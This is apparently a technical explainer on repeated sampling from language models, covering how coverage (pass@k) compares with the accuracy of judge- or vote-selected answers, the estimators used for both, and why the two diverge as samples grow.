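# The gap between coverage and judge-selected accuracy in repeated sampling

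## Repeated sampling, coverage and the problem of picking an answer

Repeated sampling means having a language model attempt the same problem many times and then keeping one of the attempts. It works because two runs on the same prompt usually produce different texts. The model writes in small units called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

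A setting called temperature controls how much the runs differ. The program picks token i with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the model's raw score for that token and T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the highest-scoring token approaches one, and all attempts come out alike. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding. At a positive temperature, the program sometimes picks less likely tokens, so two attempts can diverge early in their reasoning. The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their smaller models was most successful at writing correct Python functions at a temperature of 0.2 when it had a single attempt, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred and only one needed to work.

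A candidate is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning and the final answer. A pool is the fixed set of candidates generated for one problem. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Adding a candidate to a pool never removes a correct one, so coverage never falls as pools grow, and it can rise substantially. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

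High coverage is of little use without a way to pick the correct answer. A model that gave every possible text some small probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts, but its user would have to search through endless, mostly wrong answers. Selection accuracy is the share of problems for which the one candidate picked from k is correct. The coverage-selection gap is coverage minus selection accuracy at the same k on the same pool. Some papers use the term "generation-verification gap", including *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which applies it to cases where a model produces a correct response but it goes unidentified.

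### Ways of picking

The simplest method, majority vote, needs no second model and returns the final answer that occurs most often in the pool. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for sampled reasoning, on the hypothesis that sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while faulty ones reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Voting requires final answers that a program can count as equal, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is unsuitable for essays, where two correct responses will almost never match.

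Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution's text, adjusted for length. Accuracy hardly changed, at 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. They saw this as a reason other researchers had trained separate models to rank solutions.

A judge is any model that scores or compares candidates without seeing the right answer. A reward model is a judge trained to give better candidates higher scores. It can be trained on human preferences between responses or on labels of correctness. *V-STaR* (2024) describes a method for training on correctness labels, which is to sample several candidates for each training problem, label each one as correct or incorrect, and train the model to predict the label. A general-purpose language model can also serve as a judge if prompted to grade one candidate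 or choose between two. Best-of-k selection scores all k candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

For some tasks, an exact checker can replace the judge. An exact checker is a program that determines whether a candidate is correct and can be run when the answer is picked. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, has a proof checker that does this for formal proofs. Running an exact checker on the candidates until one passes makes selection accuracy equal to coverage.

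An answer key is the set of hidden reference answers or tests that researchers use to grade an experiment after the choice has been made. Word problems in a benchmark come with an answer key, but a person who brings a new word problem to a model doesn't have one. Coverage on a word-problem benchmark is therefore the score of an oracle, an imagined selector that picks a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. No real selector can score higher on the same pool.

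### Early appearances

The gap between the oracle and a real selector was already visible in 2021. Chen and colleagues used Codex-S, a model tuned to write short Python functions, to generate 100 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. An oracle using the tests to pick an attempt would have solved 77.5% of the problems. Picking the attempt with the highest average probability per token solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt.

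Later that year, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K and a trained judge for it. When the judge selected among its answers, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model answering once. Accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the judge scores highly.

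AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, used many more samples. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) generated up to a million programs per problem and limited themselves to ten submissions. They discarded the roughly 99% of programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. The contest's hidden tests served as the answer key. Filtering and grouping improved the results considerably, but Li and colleagues still reported a "large gap" between their results and what perfect selection would have achieved.

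### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind, shaped current research on the subject. It measured coverage across several kinds of task. On formal proofs and code, a program could check each candidate, so gains in coverage led directly to more solved problems. There was no such program for the mathematics word problems.

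They took 128 random test problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a generally harder collection. Two of Meta's Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 independent attempts at every problem, at a temperature of 0.6 and with five worked examples in the prompt. An attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, whatever the reasoning before it. Brown and colleagues then compared coverage with three ways of picking an answer:

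- majority vote over the final answers;
- best-of-k selection with a reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B;
- a majority vote in which the reward model's score set the weight of each candidate's vote.

For each value of k, they drew 100 random subsets of k attempts from the pool, applied every method to the same subsets and averaged the results.

On 128 MATH problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the accuracy of the selector that gained the most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. (An earlier version of the paper showed the same pattern with slightly lower figures, with coverage rising from 79.8% to 95.3% and selection accuracy from 38.7% to 39.8%.) The hundredfold increase in samples produced correct answers to about 20 more problems, but the selector answered only about one more correctly. At 10,000 samples, 126 problems had at least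 one correct answer among their samples. The selector chose a correct answer for 53 of these and a wrong one for the other 73.

A difference of one problem in a set of 128 could easily be chance, but chance can't explain the 73 missed problems. The reward model ranked high for reasoning on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for such models, so it was not an obviously poor choice. All three methods did better than a single attempt, but their accuracy levelled off at around 100 samples while coverage kept rising.

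The gap between coverage and judge-selected accuracy would be much less interesting if it came from lucky guesses. The answer key for these problems contains only final answers, so a model that makes 10,000 attempts might sometimes write nonsense and still reach the right number. Coverage would count those attempts as solutions, but a judge would find nothing in the text to set them apart, and verifying one would be no easier than solving the problem from scratch.

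Brown and colleagues tested this by grading by hand 105 chains of reasoning from the 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They graded three chains per problem, all from attempts whose final answer matched the answer key, and sorted the problems by how often the model solved them.

| Share of attempts with the right answer | Problems in the band | Chains read | Sound | Unsound | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
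| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Ninety-six of the 105 chains were sound. The top row matters most because it covers problems where correct answers were rare, so lucky guesses should be most common there. Even in that row, 11 of the 12 chains with a valid answer key followed correct steps. Correct candidates were thus usually backed by sound written reasoning, which a better judge could have used to identify them.

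The evidence is limited because it comes from the easier of the two benchmarks, and the row for rarely solved problems is based on five problems, one of them faulty. It also covers only successful attempts, while a judge has to tell those from failures, and a wrong solution can read as smoothly as a right one. The hand check makes luck an unlikely explanation for most of the coverage on GSM8K, but it does not show how hard the judge's task was.

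The faulty problem asks for a gambler's average loss over three races. He loses $5, wins $11 and then loses one and a half times his winnings, which is $16.50. The answer key uses $15 for that last loss, which gives an average of $3 per race instead of $3.50. The 70-billion-parameter model never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem on which it had no success. The smaller model did give that answer, and the experiment recorded those attempts as correct, so with enough samples a model can match even a mistaken key. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues dropped the problem from *Monkey Business*, their public release of the pools, and kept 127.

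These models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe how MathArena, a platform that tests AI systems on mathematics, retired its competition problems and moved to questions taken from new research papers. The best model there, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 80.6%. The 41% on MATH therefore doesn't show what AI can do now. The gap between coverage and selected accuracy still appears in newer work, however. On hard problems in formal geometry, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a gap of 22.45 percentage points at 8 samples and 30.94 at 16, again with both measured on identical pools.

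### A test for judges

Researchers first saw the gap as an obstacle, because extra sampling improves accuracy little without a good way to choose among the candidates. They can also use it to evaluate the judge. The usual method is to have people mark each of the judge's verdicts as right or wrong, which is slow and, on hard material, unreliable. With a graded pool, researchers can let the judge choose a candidate for every problem and look up whether the choice was correct, so nobody has to label individual verdicts. They can then compare the judge's accuracy with that of a random pick to see how much the judge helps, and with the oracle's to see how much it could still improve. Some papers report the result as recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves.

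*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) builds such a test for the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. It takes prompts from benchmarks with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each, and discards every prompt on which a model got all the responses right or all of them wrong, because the judge's choice can't affect accuracy on those prompts.

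Researchers still need an answer key to compute coverage and selection accuracy. They therefore can't run this test on problems whose answers nobody knows, which is where judges are needed most.

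## Measuring both curves on one set of samples

A coverage curve and a selection curve are comparable only if they describe the same candidates. If they come from separate runs, one run may have been luckier, or may have used a setting that suits one of the curves. The distance between them then mixes the judge's mistakes with differences between the pools. Researchers avoid this by generating one pool per problem, saving it, and computing everything from it:

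1. Fix the generator: the model, the prompt, the temperature, the length limit and any tools.
2. Draw N independent candidates for each problem and save them, so that k can take any value up to N.
3. Grade every candidate with the answer key. Let c be the number of correct candidates in a pool.
4. Have the judge score or compare the candidates blind, with access to the problem and the candidates but not to the key or the grades.
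5. Compute coverage and selection accuracy at each k, first for each problem and then as an average over problems.

The best setting for coverage may not be the best one for selection. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found this with an image generator and a judge that picked one of several images drawn for the same prompt. The generator's guidance setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. On 87 trial prompts, coverage at 32 images was higher with a guidance of 2.5 than with 7 (78.2% against 75.9%), but the judge, choosing from 16 images, did better at 7 (57.5% against 54.8%). Bhatnagar chose 7 before generating any test images, so the test results couldn't influence the choice.

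Chen and colleagues plotted coverage at the best temperature for each k. This fairly represents what a generator can do, but the curve combines results from several pools of samples, so a selection curve from any one pool would not be comparable with it.

The grades in step 3 must not come from the judge scores in step 4. Judge scores contain errors, and the top scorer among k candidates is likely to be one that the judge scored too high. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) studies this problem for judges that can score the same candidate several times. It shows that, with K saved scores per candidate, an estimate of the winner's expected score can be unbiased in general only if the selector uses fewer than K scores to choose. Even an unbiased estimate measures only the judge's average score for the winner, so the winner's correctness must still be checked against the answer key.

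A grader that merely resembles the judge can also give misleading results. Bhatnagar compared the image the judge picked from 16 with a single image from a further-trained version of the generator. The two scored the same when the grader was a model of the same kind as the judge. People grading the same images scored the picked ones 5.5 points lower than the single ones, because the automatic grader had accepted more of the judge's mistakes.

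### The coverage estimate

For a problem with c correct candidates in a pool of N, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. C(N, k) counts all subsets of k candidates. C(N − c, k) counts the subsets that contain only wrong ones. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random subset has no correct candidate. Chen and colleagues adopted the formula because generating just k attempts per problem and checking whether any passed gave noisy results. They drew 200 attempts per problem and reported k up to 100.

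The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment it would average to the true value. Any k candidates from a pool of independent attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so each subset gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, either 0 or 1. The formula averages these estimates over all subsets of k candidates.

Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate, c/N, for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates coverage on average, because the formula allows the same candidate to be drawn more than once. For a pool of ten with two correct candidates, it gives 89% at k = 10, although drawing all ten always includes a correct one.

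Using a benchmark's average success rate in the same formula overestimates coverage. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reanalysed the MATH attempts, for which Brown and colleagues had released a correctness flag per sample. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 27% of its attempts. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, coverage at 100 samples would be nearly 100%. Measured coverage was 82.9%, because the model's success rate on many problems was far below its average. The formula therefore has to be applied to each problem separately.

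Large pools also cause a numerical difficulty. C(10,000, 5,000) has about 3,000 digits, which is too many for ordinary computer arithmetic. Chen and colleagues' code avoids this by cancelling the common factors, which leaves a product of c terms:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − k/(N − c + 1)) × … × (1 − k/N)

### The selection estimate

Selection accuracy has a similar formula. Suppose the judge gives every candidate one score and no two scores are equal. Rank the candidates from 1, the highest score, to N. The candidate ranked r wins a subset of k if the subset contains it and none of the r − 1 candidates above it. The other k − 1 members must then come from the N − r candidates below it, which can happen in C(N − r, k − 1) ways. Its chance of winning a random subset is therefore

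w(r) = C(N − r, k − 1) / C(N, k)

Summing w(r) over the ranks of the correct candidates gives the estimated selection accuracy for that problem. A program can avoid large numbers by starting from w(1) = k/N and multiplying by (N − r − k + 1)/(N − r) to get w(r + 1) from w(r).

*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, derives this estimator in an appendix. A simpler method is to sample k answers, check how the top-scoring one does, and repeat with new answers, but each measurement then takes k answers that aren't reused for any other k. The estimator gives the whole curve from one saved pool of N answers and their scores. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the estimator less technically. Bhatnagar, who uses the same formula for images, notes that ranking the candidates by their grades instead of the judge's scores reduces it to the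 pass@k formula, which is a convenient way to test the code.

The reinforcement learning papers *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) use nearly the same formula to estimate a different quantity, the expected highest reward among k candidates. This quantity can never fall as k grows, because the same reward is used both to rank the candidates and to score the selected one. Selection accuracy can fall, because the judge ranks the candidates but the answer key determines whether the selected one is correct.

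### One problem worked through

Take a pool of ten candidates with two correct ones, which the judge ranks second and seventh.

| k | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 37.8% | 24.4% | 13.3 |
| 5 | 77.8% | 27.8% | 50.0 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 80.0 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0 |

At k = 1 there is nothing to choose, so both curves start at 2/10.

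At k = 5 the pool has 252 subsets. Of these, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only wrong candidates, so coverage is 196/252, or 77.8%. The judge picks the second-ranked candidate in the C(8, 4) = 70 subsets that include it but not the top-ranked one. It never picks the seventh-ranked candidate, because the other four in the subset would all have to rank lower, and only three candidates do. Selection accuracy is therefore 70/252, or 27.8%.

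At k = 10, the only subset is the whole pool. It contains both correct candidates, but the judge always selects the candidate it ranks highest, which is wrong.

The judge's ranking is the same in every row. A larger k only makes it more likely that the top-ranked candidate is in the subset. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives the general form of this for an unlimited supply of candidates. Let u be a candidate's position in the judge's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the share of candidates at that position that are correct. Selection accuracy on the problem is then

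∫₀¹ Q(u) · k uᵏ⁻¹ du

At each position u, the weight k uᵏ⁻¹ depends only on k. The winner's average position is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one candidate, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. As k grows, the selection curve therefore measures the judge's accuracy closer and closer to the top of its ranking. A judge can separate poor candidates from decent ones well and still have a falling curve if the few candidates it ranks highest are wrong.

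### Scores, comparisons and lists

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each candidate separately. N calls per problem are enough for every k, and the rank formula applies directly.

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two candidates and picks the better one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had judges compare every pair in a pool, gave each winner one point, and returned the candidate with the most points. A pool of N candidates requires N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for a pool of ten and almost 50 million for a pool of 10,000. The order of the two candidates can also affect the verdict, so Zhou and colleagues added consistency checks.

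The rank formula doesn't automatically apply to pairwise judging, because one candidate can have more wins than another in the full pool but fewer within a particular subset. Ranking candidates by their wins in the full pool would let those outside a subset influence the choice within it, which they shouldn't. Saving every verdict and recounting the wins within each subset avoids this. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, using saved pools of eight candidates and averaging over subsets to get the result for each k. The recount takes little computation at that size, since a pool of eight has at most 70 subsets of any one size.

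A pairwise verdict looks decisive even when the judge has hardly any preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same pairs of responses repeatedly and also score each response out of ten. The average difference in score was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. On many questions with almost no difference in score, the pairwise winner still changed between repetitions. Evaluations that use pairwise judging should therefore repeat some comparisons to estimate how much the selection curve would change if the judge ran again.

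In listwise judging, the judge reads all k candidates together and picks one. This is closest to how a person might choose, but the judge's pick from ten candidates doesn't show what it would pick from five of them. Each subset needs a new call, so the experimenter can only test a random sample of subsets. Zhou and colleagues left this format out because none of the judges available to them could rank several responses at once. Majority vote also depends on the whole subset, but recounting votes takes almost no compute.

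### Ties

Judges often give several candidates the same score. Zhou and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 5, and the judges in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* returned only 0 or 1. Even a wide scale may not help much. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) let a judge use any score from 0 to 100, but the judge used only about 20 different scores. Larger pools make the problem worse because more candidates can share the top score. In an experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, the share of problems with a tie for first place rose from 55.6% to 92.6% as the pools grew to eight candidates.

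The fair way to break ties is at random. The rank formula can do this exactly if every candidate in a tied group is given the group's average grade before w(r) is applied. Many programs instead return the tied candidate that comes first in the file. This does no harm if the file is in random order, but if the greedy answer always comes first, for example, the selector will choose it whenever it ties for the top score.

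The effect can be large. Suppose the judge in the ten-candidate example gave its top three candidates the same score. One of the three is correct, so choosing among them at random raises expected selection accuracy at k = 10 from 0% to 33.3%, even though the judge has become less precise. Zhou and colleagues report the worst, average and best outcome over the tied candidates, which here would be 0%, 33.3% and 100%. A wide range means that much of the selection was random.

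Experimenters can also reduce the number of ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares ways of turning a judge's output into a score. A language model assigns a probability to each score it might give, and two candidates almost never have exactly the same probability-weighted average. Methods that used such continuous scores were more accurate than methods that kept a single whole number. Extending the scale from 9 to 99 levels also drastically cut ties for most of the whole-number methods. The choice of scale changes the selection curve, so it belongs in the description of the judge being tested.

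### The range of k

At k = N only one subset exists, so each problem contributes a 0 or 1 to both curves instead of an average. Selection estimates become fragile well before that point. The average rank of the winner is (N + 1)/(k + 1). With 10,000 candidates and k = 100, that rank is about 99, and the estimate draws on many candidates near the top. With k = 5,000 it is about 2, and the estimate for each problem depends on a handful of candidates. A pool should therefore be much larger than the largest k measured, and the limit Chen and colleagues set, half the pool, is already high for a selection curve.

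Stopping at too few samples can hide a decline. On Bhatnagar's prompts about objects the further-trained generator had not been rewarded for, selection accuracy peaked at 20 images and was 0.6 points lower at 32, so a test that ended at 16 would have shown only a rising curve.

### Uncertainty

Averaging over all subsets removes the noise from picking a few of them at random, but not the noise from the choice of problems, which is usually larger. Brown and colleagues drew bands around their curves showing one standard deviation across their 100 random subsets. At k = 10,000, the only subset is the entire pool, so such a band has zero width, even though the choice of the benchmark's 128 problems still adds noise.

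More attempts per problem can't make up for a shortage of problems. Two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, because they share its difficulty. Bay and Yearick describe this with ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two such attempts. For estimating average accuracy on a benchmark, n attempts at one problem are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at separately drawn problems. They estimated ρ at 0.48 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, so its 10,000 attempts per problem were worth about two.

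The usual way to express this uncertainty is a bootstrap over problems. A program draws M problems at random with replacement from a benchmark of M, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn problem keeps its whole pool, with all grades and scores. The program recomputes both curves and their difference, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Landesberg used 1,000 repetitions and Bay and Yearick 10,000. Each repetition must use the same redrawn problems for both curves, because a draw with many easy problems raises both coverage and selection accuracy. The gap between them therefore varies less than separate intervals would suggest.

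In the MATH experiment at 10,000 samples, the gap is the 73 missed problems out of 128, or 57.0%. Because this is a proportion, the standard formula gives a rough 95% interval of 48 to 66 points without a bootstrap. The gap is far from zero, but its exact size on MATH as a whole is quite uncertain.

### The raw gap and recovery

The coverage-selection gap, or raw gap, is the share of problems on which a correct candidate was available and the selector returned a wrong one. Recovery puts the selector on a scale between a baseline and the oracle:

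recovery = (selection accuracy − baseline) / (coverage − baseline)

Recovery is 0% when the selector matches the baseline, 100% when it matches the oracle, and negative when it does worse than the baseline. In the ten-candidate example, with a random candidate as the baseline, recovery is 13% at k = 5 and −25% at k = 10.

Papers use different baselines, which can change how good the same judge looks. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested several selectors on GSM-Plus, a collection of altered grade-school word problems. A single attempt was correct 49.1% of the time, and coverage at eight candidates was 83.6%.

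| Selector, k = 8 | Accuracy | Raw gap in points | Recovery over a random candidate | Recovery over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise judge | 62.8% | 20.8 | 40% | −25% |
| Majority vote | 66.9% | 16.7 | 52% | 0% |
| Pairwise judge | 75.5% | 8.1 | 77% | 51% |

The pointwise judge beat the random baseline, so its preferences contain some information about correctness. Majority vote is the more practical comparison for tasks with short answers, and the judge did worse than majority vote.

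Zhou and colleagues use the greedy answer as the baseline, so their recovery figures measure the gain over asking the model once. Greedy answers are often better than sampled ones, and in their experiments a candidate picked at random from the pool had an average recovery of −0.193. In a single pool with that value, a judge that only matched the greedy answer would have a recovery of 0 against the greedy baseline and 0.16 against a random-pick baseline. Recovery figures therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which baseline was used.

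The baseline should also come from the same problems and, where possible, the same pool of candidates. Averaging c/N over problems gives the accuracy of a random candidate without further sampling. A separate single run adds noise to both the numerator and the denominator of recovery. When coverage is only slightly above the baseline, the denominator is small, so even a little noise can change recovery a great deal. For the same reason, recovery should be computed from averages over the whole benchmark. On a single problem where every candidate is right or every candidate is wrong, recovery over a random candidate is 0/0.

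Such problems add nothing to the raw gap but still count in the average, so removing them makes the gap larger. A benchmark full of very easy or impossible problems can therefore make the raw gap look small even if the judge does badly wherever its choice matters. Removing these problems doesn't change recovery over a random candidate, because they add nothing to its numerator or denominator.

Recovery is also incomplete, because it does not measure how many problems are at stake. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Sunkaraneni and colleagues report 67.0% accuracy for a single attempt, 79.0% coverage at eight candidates and 76.4% accuracy for their selector. The selector's recovery is therefore 78%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's 77% on GSM-Plus. But the raw gap was 2.6 points on the software issues and 8.1 on the word problems, so a perfect judge would have added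 about three times as many points on the word problems.

### Both measures on the MATH results

Both measures can be calculated for the MATH experiment by taking 27% as the accuracy of a random candidate. The figures are for the selector that gained the most from additional samples.

| Version of the results | k | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Raw gap in points | Recovery over a random candidate |
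|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% | 42.4 | about 24% |
| Current | 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% | 57.0 | about 20% |
| Earlier | 100 | 79.8% | 38.7% | 41.1 | about 22% |
| Earlier | 10,000 | 95.3% | 39.8% | 55.5 | about 19% |

In both versions the gap grows by more than 14 points while recovery falls by only about 4. Rearranging the definition of recovery explains how this can happen:

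raw gap = (1 − recovery) × (coverage − baseline)

The gap grows if the selector recovers a smaller share of the possible gain or if the possible gain itself increases. In the current figures, the possible gain (coverage minus the baseline) rose from 55.9 to 71.4 points. If the selector had kept recovering the same share as it did with 100 samples, the gap would still have reached about 54 points. So nearly 12 of the 14.6 points of growth came from higher coverage, and fewer than 3 from lower recovery. Someone who saw only the raw gap might conclude that the selector had become much worse with larger pools.

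The selector turned only about 6% of the coverage gained after 100 samples into correct answers. Recovery still fell only from 24% to 20%, because most of the gains it counts had already been made by 100 samples. Someone who saw only recovery might therefore make the opposite mistake and think the selector was nearly keeping up.

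## Why the curves move apart as samples increase

Extra candidates affect the two curves differently because coverage needs only one correct candidate, while judge-selected accuracy also requires the judge to rank a correct candidate above all the wrong ones, which make up most of the pool on a hard problem.

### The shape of the coverage curve

On a problem with success rate p, coverage after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and each further attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p. If p is 0.01, the first 69 attempts halve that chance, the next 69 halve it again, and after 690 it is below 0.1%.

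Coverage climbs far more slowly on a whole benchmark than on a single problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines this difference in results from mathematics, formal proofs and attempts to get round models' safety training. Across a benchmark, the negative logarithm of coverage falls as a power of the number of attempts. When coverage is high, that quantity is close to the share of problems still unsolved, so halving that share means multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. On a single problem, halving the chance that it remains unsolved takes a fixed number of additional attempts. The paper confirms that individual problems follow this faster, exponential curve. Averaging over problems with different success rates produces the slower curve, provided enough of those rates are extremely low.

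After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems whose success rate per attempt is well above 1/k, and hardly any of those whose rate is well below it. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore mostly adds problems with a success rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. How fast coverage grows over that range depends on how many such problems the benchmark contains.

Suppose the problems' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average attempt succeeds half the time. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over the benchmark, which equals 1/(k + 1). That is 9.1% after ten attempts and 1.0% after a hundred. If every problem had p = 0.5 instead, ten attempts would leave 0.1% unsolved.

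Bay and Yearick derive the same behaviour for a broader family, the beta distributions. The unsolved share eventually falls as k^(−α), where a smaller α means more problems that the model almost never solves. Halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many for α = 1 and four times as many for α = 0.5. In the MATH experiment, the unsolved share fell from 17.1% at 100 samples to 1.56% at 10,000. It therefore halved with roughly every fourfold increase in samples, though the 1.56% figure is based on only two unsolved problems.

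The low success rates also help predict the power law's exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it from the distribution of single-attempt success rates, with about a tenth of the relative error of earlier forecasts. They equate this improvement to using two to four orders of magnitude less compute.

If a model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call these problems blind spots. A flat coverage curve does not prove that the remaining problems are blind spots, because a success rate of one in a million looks the same as zero in a pool of a thousand samples. More samples from the same model can't solve a blind spot, but samples from a second model may, if its blind spots are different.

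Correct candidates are rare on the problems that add to coverage only after many samples. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.001, a pool of 1,000 contains one correct candidate on average, and a selector has to find it among about 999 wrong ones.

### Where majority vote settles

As the pool grows, the share of candidates giving each final answer approaches the probability that the model produces that answer. Majority vote therefore converges to the model's most common answer, or mode. Its accuracy on a single problem approaches 100% if the mode is correct and 0% if it is not, so its accuracy over a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the mode is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling.

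When a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more sampling makes the vote less accurate. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in the other 60%. A vote over 11 attempts is right 25% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts about 2% of the time, because the right answer is less likely to win by chance in a larger sample. Coverage is already 99.6% at 11 attempts.

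As samples increase, the vote becomes more accurate on problems where the model's most likely answer is correct and less accurate on the others. The benchmark's curve combines these effects, so it can rise, stay level, or rise and then fall, depending on the mix of problems and how quickly the vote settles on each one.

The correct answer can win with fewer than half the votes. If the model gives it in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer reaches 10%, a vote over many samples will almost always select it. The result depends on whether the model's errors are scattered or concentrated on one wrong answer.

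Bay and Yearick measured both curves on two public collections of attempts. One was the GSM8K data from Brown and colleagues. The other contained 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

| Model and benchmark | Attempts per problem | One attempt | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
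| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | about 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, the vote's accuracy barely changed after about 64 attempts. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems the model usually got wrong, where its wrong answers varied enough that the correct answer was still the most common.

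The vote settled early because the model kept repeating a few answers. Bay and Yearick measured this with the effective number of answers, 1/Σqₐ², where qₐ is the share of attempts giving answer a. This equals 10 if ten answers are equally common, and less if some of the ten dominate. Its median on MATH-500 was about 13, out of 256 attempts. They also found that the model's success rate on a given problem barely differed across five separate sampling sessions, so drift between sessions can't explain the plateau.

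Brown and colleagues' charts for GSM8K and MATH, with one bar per problem, show that many problems have correct answers in only a small fraction of the 10,000 samples. Majority vote can succeed on such a problem only if each wrong answer appears even less often.

### A judge that accepts or rejects

A judge can choose an answer other than the most common one, so the modal ceiling does not limit its accuracy. Its accuracy has a different ceiling, which is easiest to derive for a judge that gives each candidate one of two verdicts.

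Let the judge accept correct candidates at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. A random candidate is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted candidate is correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of candidates, k, does not appear in this formula. A larger pool makes the judge more likely to accept something, but it does not make an accepted candidate more likely to be correct.

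In 10,000 attempts at a problem with p = 0.01, a model produces on average 100 correct candidates and 9,900 wrong ones. A judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90 of the correct candidates and 990 of the wrong ones, so only 8.3% of the accepted candidates are correct. If f is 0.001 instead, the judge accepts about 10 wrong candidates, and 90.1% of the accepted ones are correct.

The table shows the full curves for both judges. The selector picks at random among the candidates the judge accepts, or from the whole pool if the judge accepts none.

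| k | Coverage | Accuracy, f = 0.1 | Gap in points | Accuracy, f = 0.001 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0 | 1.0% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.7% | 3.9 | 8.7% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 8.3% | 55.1 | 57.1% | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 8.3% | 91.7 | 90.1% | 9.9 |

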